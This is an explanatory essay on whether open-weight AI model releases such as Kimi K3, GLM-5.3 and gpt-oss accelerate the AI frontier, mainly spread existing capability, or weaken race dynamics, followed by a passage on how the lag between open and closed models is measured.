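# Do open-weight AI releases speed up the frontier, or mainly spread what it has already reached?

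## What an open-weight release is, and what it would mean for one to speed the frontier

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published open-weight large language models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, so outsiders can use them only through a service the developer controls. The best open-weight models are now close enough to the best closed ones that governments and companies argue about the effects of open-weight releases.

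One of those arguments is about whether open-weight releases speed up AI. Some people think they advance the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, sooner than it would otherwise move, and push developers to race. Others think the releases mainly spread abilities that closed labs already had. A third group expects them to reduce the profit from being first, and so weaken the incentive to hurry. These groups often mean different things by "speeding up AI" and compare the actual world with different hypothetical ones. Agreeing on a definition and a comparison would resolve some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

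### What a download contains

A language model computes its output from the input using a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model text and practice tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights file has the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (TechNews, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. The page for its successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* (Moonshot AI), on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers the files along with a written description, a licence and a few lines of code that start the model.

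People with the file can run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone. They can also train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), study its internal computations, which a closed service hides, and remove its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, point out that after release the developer cannot see what people do with the model and cannot recall it.

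A model that anyone is free to download can still be too expensive for most people to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Beyond Release* what hardware two large open-weight models of that period needed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors even at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000 without the servers to hold them. DeepSeek V3 needed eight of the newer H200s, which cost about $256,000. Kimi K3 is several times larger than Llama 3.1 405B, and most people who use a model of that size will rent it from a company that hosts it. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, by contrast, runs on a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*.

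Licences add conditions, some of them aimed at companies that host the models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, divides licences into permissive ones, which allow nearly any use, and custom ones. Kimi K3's licence requires firms that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

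Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data, the training code and the record of failed experiments private. That record may be very useful to anyone attempting the next model. Fortune (2026) noted that even most open-weight providers do not fully disclose their data. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models released with their data and code, such as OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Developers publish their failures even less often, though Meta released a training logbook with its OPT model in 2022. James Landay, a director at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls weights released alone "open distribution" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

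### Weights and papers

Developers often publish a technical paper near the time they publish the weights, and commentators tend to treat the two as one event. Judging whether a release speeds the frontier requires separating them, because they help different people. A lab that already has a better model gains little from running a weaker one, but it may gain from reading how the weaker model's developers saved computing power. A hospital or a small software firm has many uses for the model but none for the paper.

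Kimi K3 illustrates the difference between releasing a model's weights and describing how it was made. Moonshot AI opened the model as a paid service on 16 July 2026. *月之暗面发布Kimi K3模型权重、技术报告* (第一财经, 2026) reports that on 27 July the company released the weights, a technical report and three pieces of the software behind the model's training. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, credits new architecture and better training and data recipes for an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the previous model, Kimi K2. Scaling efficiency here means roughly how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing. If a leading closed lab copied some of that gain, the description would have been the useful part, and Moonshot AI could have published it without the weights.

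Outsiders do adopt such methods. The new architecture includes Kimi Delta Attention, which helps the model carry information across a long text. By September 2026, a group of academics including Frank Hutter and Volkan Cevher had analysed and extended it in *Complex KDA* (2026). Such work depends on knowing the method, which is awkward to learn from a 1.56-terabyte file. Landay likewise points out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reached other labs as published research.

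Releasing a model's weights also reveals part of how it was built. Running the model requires code that specifies its architecture, so the design becomes public even when no paper explains it. The mix of data and the sequence of training steps can still remain undisclosed.

### Releases from Llama 2 to Ergo

RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* traces openness in AI to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model whose makers distributed the weights. OpenAI released the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. It held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of spam among other reasons, and released it nine months later. As the commercial prospects grew, more developers kept their models closed. The releases below come up most in arguments about the frontier, and each is dated by when its weights became public.

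| Weights public | Model | Developer | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta, US | Largest version has 70 billion parameters |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 405 billion parameters |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | Reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | Two models, the larger able to run on a single 80-gigabyte processor |
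| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion parameters; on sale as a service from 16 July |
| 28 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Two extra weeks of safety evaluation before release |
| Early November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Kimi K3 with further training; on sale as a service from 23 October |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion parameters |

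The months up to August 2025 come from Lambert's timeline. The date and the extra evaluation for GLM-5.3 come from IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that release on 5 November. According to GeekWire, gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight release in more than five years. Ergo is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

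### Three outcomes under one name

People who say that a release "accelerates AI" may mean that the frontier reaches some level of capability sooner, that more people gain access to capabilities some lab had already reached, or that developers take less care or release their models earlier than they otherwise would. Each of these can happen without the other two.

Suppose a closed lab called Alder has the best model in the world. It expects to finish a better one on 1 October, test it for eight weeks and put it on sale in late November. A smaller company, Birch, already sells access to a model somewhat weaker than Alder's current one. In June, Birch publishes that model's weights.

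Thousands of clinics and small firms that could not send their data to an outside service might download Birch's model, while Alder keeps to its timetable. Many more people would then have a capability that already existed, but nothing else would change.

Now suppose instead that Birch's model is so large that almost nobody new can run it, but Alder's engineers can. They study it, find a design that trains faster than theirs, and finish their own model on 1 August. They still test it for eight weeks. The frontier advances two months earlier than it would have, even though access to Birch's model has barely widened and Alder has been just as careful.

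Or suppose that few people run the model and Alder's engineers learn nothing from it, but Alder's sales staff fear, wrongly, that customers are about to leave for something free. Alder still reaches the new level on 1 October, as planned, but it tests for two weeks instead of eight and starts selling in the middle of the month.

In that last story, an observer who looks only at released models would wrongly conclude that the frontier had sped up, because the new model reaches the market six weeks early. So it helps to say "public frontier" when counting only released models. The public frontier can differ a lot from the frontier itself. For example, RedMonk mentions that Anthropic decided not to make its Mythos model public, for fear that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws.

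If Alder's rivals respond by shortening their own tests, the result is what the literature calls race dynamics, in which each developer moves faster or takes less care because it fears being overtaken. A lab with that fear may also spend more on training, which would move the frontier, so these outcomes will often occur together. Each still requires different evidence. Download counts can show that a model spread, but not when Alder finished training or how long it tested.

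A release also can't directly raise the frontier if the model trails the best closed one. Moonshot AI's own launch post ranked Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came unusually close to the top for an open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites a score of 55 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Such a release can speed the frontier only through what other people do next, such as copying a method, using the model in their own research or changing how much they invest.

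### A closed twin as the comparison

Whether a release sped up the frontier depends on what the actual world is compared with. In many arguments, the comparison is implicitly with a world in which the model does not exist, which combines the effect of openness with the effect of having one more competitor.

The launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the effect of open weights is hard to separate from the effect of competition. On 23 October 2026 Willison noted that Moonshot AI was charging half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The weights were not yet public, so if the price alarmed anyone at Anthropic that day, an equally cheap and capable model that was permanently closed would have alarmed them just as much.

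A better comparison is with a world where the rival still trains the same model at the same time and sells access to it, but never publishes the weights. The difference between the two worlds is the effect of openness. It includes other companies hosting the model at their own prices, users running it on private data, and engineers looking inside it. Another developer getting near the frontier is not part of it, because that happens in both worlds. If the developer also published a paper, we also need to ask whether it would have done so without releasing the weights, since the paper alone would pass on many of the same methods.

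In the invented case, the clinics and the engineers clearly pass this test, because neither could have done what they did with a closed model. Alder's nervous sales staff are a harder case. Openness caused the shorter testing if they feared a free model in particular, but not if any strong competitor would have frightened them.

Tse and colleagues reason in a similar way about risk. Their framework leaves out the danger of humans losing control of AI because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, has an interest in that conclusion, and a lack of evidence supports it only weakly. But Tse and colleagues are right to compare open release with proprietary release.

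Open-weight models are often closed for a short time after launch, so a closed version briefly exists for comparison. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, when they publish them at all. In principle, one could observe what changes on the day the weights appear, but two weeks is too short for most of the disputed effects to show. Competitors can also react before the weights arrive when a developer promises a date in advance, as Moonshot AI does.

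The test has two weaknesses. First, it assumes the model would have been trained whether or not it was released openly, but some developers train models in order to give them away. Nvidia, as RedMonk observes, can cover the cost of its open models from the hardware sales they help generate. If open release were banned, some of these models might never be trained, so the test doesn't necessarily show what a ban would do. Second, the test considers releases one at a time. If Birch had kept its model closed, Alder's engineers might have learned the same trick from another open model a month later. Each release would then appear to have little effect, even if open releases together had advanced the frontier a good deal.

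## Three views: open releases speed the frontier, spread it, or weaken the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined openness as a general practice rather than individual releases. He knew of no earlier academic work on the subject. He asked whether openness makes AI arrive sooner and whether it makes the competition to build it closer, and he was much surer of his answer to the second question.

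His paper contains early versions of arguments that opposing camps now make. The acceleration view is that open releases speed up the frontier, the diffusion view is that they mainly spread existing abilities, and the dampening view is that they weaken the race. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and several of the writers below make claims that support a view they don't share.

### The case that open releases speed the frontier

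The acceleration view rests on roughly these premises:

1. AI developers build on one another's work, and they do so faster and more cheaply when the work is public.
2. Public work brings more developers close to the frontier than would otherwise get there.
3. A leader with close followers cannot slow down without risking the lead.
4. When others can copy a model cheaply, its developer responds by hurrying to the next one, not by giving up.

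If the first premise is true, the frontier advances sooner, even without the other three. Those three explain why developers might also take less care as they advance it.

Bostrom gave the first premise qualified support. He expected less secrecy to improve the flow of information between organisations and reduce duplicated research. His best guess was that progress would speed up if a single developer chose to be more open, though he cited an economic model in which even a philanthropist who gives research away crowds out so much commercial work that growth falls. A law or norm that pushed every developer to be more open would take away some of the profits that pay for research, and he could not tell whether progress would then speed up or slow down.

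Bostrom limited that guess to theoretical work and better production processes, not products that compete directly with commercial ones. A large open-weight model is such a product. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights, so his paper gives much more support to the view that published methods speed up progress than to the view that published weights do. He also expected the effect on speed to be modest.

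He was more worried about how close the race would become. If everyone has the same algorithms, he reasoned, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build something near the state of the art. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. A leader that is two years ahead can wait, but one that is only three months ahead would lose the lead to somebody less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards. The same goes for any safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable.

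Open weights would probably make the race even closer than Bostrom's argument implies. He expected computing power and data to remain unequal, but weights are the product of both. A follower that downloads them gets the result of a training run it could not have afforded, although it still has to pay for the next run itself.

Bostrom accepted that openness might do no such harm while dangerous systems are still far off, because anything published now would have spread by the time it mattered. This defence of openness gets weaker as AI advances.

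In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) defined open-sourcing as making a model's architecture and weights public. They divided AI progress into discovering new applications, safety research, and gains in capability at the frontier. They thought open release helps applications most. It can also help capability, because academics and independent developers with access to a strong model will try a wide range of ideas, and the leading labs can adopt the ones that work. Working with open models also trains people whom those labs later hire.

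However, Seger and colleagues expected the advances to come "nearly exclusively" from frontier labs, since only those labs could combine the outside ideas with enormous training runs. They put the computing cost of a new model at $10 million to $100 million and cited a projection that it would reach $1 billion to $10 billion within years. They describe how open models could speed up the frontier by giving closed labs ideas to build on, but they don't estimate how much time this would save.

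### Four channels from a weaker model to the frontier

People who think open releases speed up the frontier point to four ways a model behind the frontier can do this, some of which depend more than others on the weights being public.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anyone with a model's weights can produce as many outputs as their hardware allows, and no developer can cut off their access, which helps weaker developers catch up. A frontier lab gains directly only where the open model does something better than the lab's own models. Most of the political trouble comes from cases where developers of open-weight models train them on the outputs of closed ones. A company that never published its weights could do the same, so this copying is not an effect of openness. But publishing the weights does pass the copied ability on to everyone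 else.

**Shared methods** are the most direct channel. A closed lab reads how a rival saved computing power, tries the technique at its own scale, and gets a better model from the same hardware. This can happen even if the lab loses no customers and feels no threat. But as with Kimi K3, the useful part may be the technical report rather than the weights.

**Commoditization** occurs when a capability becomes available from many interchangeable suppliers at close to the cost of providing it. When a dozen hosting companies offer the same open-weight model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. A closed lab can then earn a good margin only on what the open model cannot yet do, which gives the lab a reason to release its next model quickly.

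Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in June 2026 that labs depend on the few months after a release, before competitors appear and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that every week of delay uses up part of that time. Ball attributed the shrinking margins to competition in general, but free models of near-frontier quality would presumably shorten the period further.

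**Competitive pressure** depends on what labs expect, so a lab that fears being overtaken can hurry even while its sales are still growing. Governments can react the same way. An open-weight release may cause more alarm than a closed one because it is so visible and nobody can withdraw it.

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz relies on the last two channels. He describes an industry in which closed models lead and open ones rapidly copy them, and argues that this competition tends to speed up innovation. His examples are OpenAI halving its cost of running models, Moonshot AI's new attention design, and the rush to catch up with Anthropic's Fable. These are decent evidence that competition speeds up innovation but weaker evidence that openness does, since rivals rushed to catch up with Fable even though it is a closed model.

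### The same belief, feared and welcomed

People can accept every premise of the acceleration view and still disagree about whether to publish weights because, as Bostrom showed, they may value future generations differently. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, he noted, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want very advanced AI, and the longer lives it might bring, to come early. Someone who values future generations equally will care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe than about getting advanced AI a few years sooner, and so will think the earlier arrival doesn't justify a closer race.

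The companies that signed an open letter dated 24 July 2026 welcome at least some of what Bostrom worried about. The letter urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined. The later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organisations.

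The signatories wrote that open weights create competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications, and that this competition "spurs innovation" and lowers costs. They also defended distillation as a common, long-established technique, but conceded that some ways of extracting value from closed models are unlawful. In his first post on X, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, linked to the letter and wrote that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion", a phrase that comes from Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*. In August, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) made the related argument that the best answer to strong Chinese models is to innovate faster, and that banning them would reduce the incentive to do so.

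"Innovation" in these texts may not mean advancing the frontier. Most of the letter is about getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Its signatories recommend reserving frontier-scale models for problems that need them and using cheaper, specialised models for everything else. They expect the world to judge American leadership by how widely AI spreads, not by one frontier model. Apart from its passages on competition and distillation, the letter is consistent with the diffusion view.

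The signatories' interests vary. Nvidia sells processors to people who run both open and closed models, and many of the smaller companies build products on open weights. OpenAI and Google earn their money from closed models, so their support is harder to explain by self-interest, although signing requires little of them.

### The case that open releases mainly spread what exists

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at Ai2, thinks that excited talk of open models catching up is usually overblown. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, gives the diffusion view most of its premises:

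1. Reaching a level of capability first takes more computing power, data and research than reaching it later.
2. The closed labs have far more of all three, so they get there first.
3. Developers of open-weight models repeat the result some months later, partly by training on the closed models' outputs.
4. By then the closed labs have moved on, and they have little to learn from a model weaker than their own.
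5. An open release therefore mainly changes who can use a capability, what they pay and how much control they have over it.

Lambert explains why the cycle does not end with open models winning. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task collapses. Meanwhile, the best closed models become capable of new and more valuable tasks, and people keep paying for those. He thinks by far the most likely outcome is that open models keep trailing by months. He was surprised that they have stayed so close, because he expected the resources of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to widen the gap.

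Lambert has reasons to promote open models, since he makes them and his publication, Interconnects AI, is among the later signatories of the industry letter. That gives some extra weight to his view that they are not about to catch up. But he was writing in February 2026, before Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The premise that closed labs learn little from open models is the weakest of the five, and Lambert gives reasons to doubt it. He expects open models to have their biggest influence through fundamental research and worldwide adoption, both of which move slowly. When Meta's Llama was the leading open model, researchers in the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and their findings shaped later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken that role. Lambert adds that language-model research now moves fast enough for such findings to reach the frontier sooner than findings from basic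 research normally would. If he is right, open models could speed up the frontier even if they never catch up with it.

He also describes ways open developers could take the lead. Someone might find a way to merge expert models that different groups trained separately, or to cut the cost of training a hundredfold. He thinks such a discovery is most likely in China, where many labs build on one another's published work. Either discovery would undermine the diffusion view's first premise, because being first would no longer take the most resources.

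American companies also seem to plan their releases in line with the diffusion view. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, describes an unspoken consensus to publish weights behind the frontier and keep the most capable models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might not publish future ones. The commentary criticizes this pattern, arguing that it leaves everybody dependent on a few large firms. Still, if a company only publishes what it has already surpassed, its releases will mostly spread existing capability.

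Moonshot AI, by contrast, published Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of putting the model on sale. Ball's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, is that hardly anyone would pay for a Chinese model below the frontier and that Chinese companies lack the computing power to serve many customers themselves. This is a rival's account of their motives, but the idea that they release weights because they are behind fits the diffusion view well. It also implies that some of these companies might keep their weights private if they took the lead.

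#### Amodei on why openness is beside the point

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the industry letter on 27 July 2026 in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote about national security and did not directly discuss whether open releases speed up the frontier, but his reasoning about who leads and who follows matches the diffusion view.

Amodei believes that computing power decides who leads. He cites scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power to train them. China produces relatively few advanced chips, so he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation lets Chinese developers do better than their chips would otherwise allow, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the US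 frontier but not level with it.

His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than any American one and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. He wrote that whether anyone publishes the weights is "irrelevant" to this worry. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. Openness matters more to his secondary worry, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, because a developer loses control of published weights. He wants stricter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

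Someone who thinks open releases speed up the frontier could object to the word "irrelevant", because published weights and methods might help a government build the secret model. This objection is weak for China and Chinese models. Beijing could probably obtain Moonshot AI's weights whether or not the company published them, so a closed version of Kimi K3 would be just as useful to its army. The objection is stronger for other authoritarian states, which cannot order a Chinese or American company to hand over its weights but can download published ones. Those states would still need a great many chips to get from a downloaded model to one that beats the frontier.

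Amodei's company sells closed models, and his critics accused him of wanting to protect that business, which he denies. Whatever his motives, his argument about secret models depends on the claim that chips determine who reaches the frontier more than shared knowledge does. The acceleration view's case for shared methods partly challenges that claim.

### The case that open releases weaken the race

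Jessica Taylor took the opposite position from the acceleration view in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (2024), which she posted on the forum LessWrong under the name jessicata. Her guess was that open models reduce race dynamics, if they have any effect on them. The argument runs:

1. A customer who can have an open model for nothing will pay for a closed model only what the closed model is worth beyond it.
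2. The better the open model, the less a closed lab can earn from a model of any given quality.
3. A lab trains a stronger model when it expects the extra revenue to repay the cost.
4. If the lab expects open models to improve soon, it can expect less extra revenue from the stronger model, and so it has less reason to train it.

Suppose a closed model is worth $1,000 a month to a law firm and a free one is worth $700. The closed lab can charge the firm at most $300. If next year's free model will be worth $900 to the firm, a lab deciding now whether to train a better model has to take that into account.

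Taylor set this out in a simple mathematical model where a better open model either reduces the incentive to race or leaves it unchanged, depending on what the closed lab already has and what it expects. She did not find the result surprising. Patents and copyright exist because people invest more in ideas when they can profit from them, so free substitutes should reduce investment. Bostrom had made the same point about monopoly profits in 2017, citing the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

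He also listed reasons why firms would keep innovating without those profits. Copying takes time, so the originator has the idea to itself for a while. Doing original research maintains a firm's ability to understand other people's research. The originator may own something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads, such as a consulting business. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. These reasons limit how much investment we should expect to lose under the dampening view.

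Taylor's model has a single closed company, identical customers and no motive except profit. She noted that it leaves out several things, including that open models may make closed models easier to train. That is the shared-methods channel, so her argument is not evidence against it. A lab might have less to gain from a better model and still build it sooner because a rival's paper has made it cheaper to build. Taylor asked anyone who still thinks open models increase race dynamics to state their economic assumptions. That is a fair request, because many proponents of the acceleration view assume that a lab under pressure will hurry without asking what the lab gains by it.

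#### Ball, who regrets the effect

Dean Ball of OpenAI has since made an argument similar to Taylor's. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 went on sale, he wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further capital spending on AI. Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, reports that Ball refined this claim when questioned. He thinks open models speed up AI adoption about as much as closed ones do, but slow the frontier's advance because investors will not pay for training runs whose results soon have a free equivalent. He could imagine a future in which only governments fund frontier models.

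Ball's critics quickly pointed out that he works for a company that competes with open models. One of them, Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that using AI to solve real problems is also a kind of acceleration. They disagree mostly about what "acceleration" means, and both could be right if open models spread AI's benefits faster and slow the frontier.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, disputes the economics of Ball's argument. He argues that if customers keep paying for frontier capability, free substitutes are little threat to investment in it, and if they switch, the extra capability was not worth the price. Stout thinks Ball cannot claim both that the frontier stays valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. He also cites Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of commercial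 ones and that companies then used to build Android and much of the cloud business. This is a good reply to the prediction that private investment will vanish, but it doesn't rule out a smaller reduction, which would be enough for the dampening view to be right about the direction of the effect.

In remarks in June and July, Ball first described labs for which every week of delay is costly, then said that open models slow AI down. Both can be true, because a lab with only a few months to earn from a model has good reason to rush out the one it has finished, while its investors have good reason to spend less on the next one. Developers could therefore become more hurried while the frontier advances more slowly, which people will miss if they use "race" for both the developers' hurry and the frontier's pace.

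#### Sharing the prize, and governments that do not need a profit

Bostrom offered another argument that openness could weaken the race, one that does not depend on revenue. If developers expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even when somebody else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety, and cooperation becomes easier. But he also noted that a lab gives its rivals little assurance if it can stop publishing whenever it likes, so they may race just as hard in case it does.

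Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open* (2026), a commentary, extends the idea to nations. It suggests that if the United States and China treated civilian AI as a global public good, this could weaken the arms-race story that helps justify about a trillion dollars of spending in 2026. But it assumes that both countries will continue their national security programmes regardless, and these are what most concern people who fear a race between governments.

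Readers who replied to Taylor's post argued that open models might even strengthen the race between governments. A government that considers itself hopelessly behind in AI may spend its money on other defences. If a near-frontier model then becomes free to download, the government's researchers can learn from it, and catching up may look possible enough for the government to enter the race. A company in the same position would get the same technical help, but its expected profits would shrink. A government cares little about profits and may instead want a decisive lead over other countries, which a free model does not make less valuable.

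One reader objected that this is really a point about open models making AI easier to build, which would also encourage a company that is behind. That seems right, but the difference in motives remains. Taylor's premises concern what customers will pay, so they hardly apply to an organisation that doesn't need customers. Another reply was that founders of successful start-ups tend to be unusually confident that they will win, so poor profit prospects may take a long time to slow them down, and meanwhile they push to stay ahead.

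### The facts that would separate the views

Much of the disagreement is about what has happened or is likely to happen, and some possible answers would fit more than one view.

1. **How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, and is the lag changing?** The diffusion view needs closed labs to keep arriving first. A steady lag would not refute the acceleration view, because the leaders and their followers could both be moving faster than they would have without open releases.

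2. **Who learns from whom through distillation?** If open developers mostly learn from closed models, distillation shortens the lag and does little directly for the frontier. The acceleration view would gain if frontier labs, or rivals close enough to worry them, were training on what open models produce.

3. **Do closed labs use the methods that open developers publish?** If they do, and save much time by it, the acceleration view is right about at least one channel, whatever happens to prices.

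4. **Do free near-frontier models raise or lower investment in the frontier?** Both sides expect closed labs to lose pricing power. Holders of the acceleration view expect the labs to respond by training the next model sooner, and holders of the dampening view expect them to invest less.

5. **Do open releases make labs and governments hurry?** A lab might cut its safety testing without spending any more on training, and governments might speed up while companies slow down. The useful evidence is about changes in testing, release dates and public spending, and about whether a closed rival would have caused them anyway.

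6. **What would open-weight followers do if the leaders deliberately slowed down?** If followers advance mainly by copying closed models, they should slow down too once they have caught up. If they can advance on their own, a leader that pauses would lose its lead, as Bostrom feared.

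## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and what the lag can show

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by between two and ten months, depending on what people test and how they measure the lag. Most estimates from 2026 lie between three and seven months. These estimates are good evidence that closed labs nearly always reach a level of capability first, but much weaker evidence about whether open releases make those labs move faster.

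### How to compute a lag

Researchers express the distance between open and closed models either in points or in time. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. The lag is how long ago a closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. Write O(t) for the best open-weight score on day t, C(t) for the best closed score, and F(s) for the first day on which any closed model scored s or more. Then:

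- capability gap on day t = C(t) − O(t)
- lag on day t = t − F(O(t))

When nobody releases a model, the gap stays the same and the lag grows by one day each day. A new best closed model widens the gap at once, but the lag keeps growing at the same rate. A new best open-weight model narrows the gap and usually shortens the lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example of how the lag grows daily. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the index Raschka used, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had come out, though Kimi K3.1 Pro itself had not changed. The best closed model on that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so the gap was 31 points. If Fable 5.2 had scored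 400, the gap would have been 63 points, but the lag would still have been 93 days.

So "64 days behind" and "93 days behind" are both correct, and a lag is hard to interpret without its date. The lag also depends on which release event is counted. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot AI unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Counting to the day the model went on sale gives a lag of 52 days, which better measures how far Moonshot AI trails Anthropic. The 64-day figure is better for how long people had to wait for a download.

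Measures that date a model by the release of its weights also count safety delays as lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai spent an extra two weeks on safety work for GLM-5.3, which puts the model two weeks further behind on all of these measures.

Raschka also calculated earlier models' lags on the day their weights came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Even with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days included, there is no clear trend. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, but it was only the best American open-weight model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag of open-weight models as a group depends only on the best of them, so a single model's lag can be longer.

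### Comparing models that took different tests

To measure lags over several years, researchers need a score that means roughly the same thing throughout, and a single benchmark rarely provides one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that two models of different ability may both score 0% if the benchmark is too hard for them, or 100% if it is too easy. A benchmark can only rank models that score in between, and models now pass through that range quickly.

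The paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way around this. It sets out a statistical method that estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks in this way. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index, the one Raschka used, as an estimate from item response theory, a method familiar from school and psychological testing. In a common version of that theory, a model of capability c taking a test of difficulty d has an expected score of

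1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of a, c and d that best reproduce all the scores on record.

Epoch AI refits the ECI scale when new results arrive, which can change old scores. In October 2025 it reported an average gap of 7 points and compared it to the distance between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. In the data behind its May 2026 estimate, those two models are less than 3 points apart, and the average gap is 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap may therefore have grown by much more than the one point that separates the two reported figures.

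Artificial Analysis' better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that the firm replaces from time to time, so it is useful for comparing models in the same month but a poor guide to change over time. For example, Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026, while its improved successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October.

### The estimates so far

Epoch AI has used the ECI for two estimates of the general lag, and has also measured the lag in hacking and in reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists all four results with their dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured hacking skills separately in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

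| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability (ECI), January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
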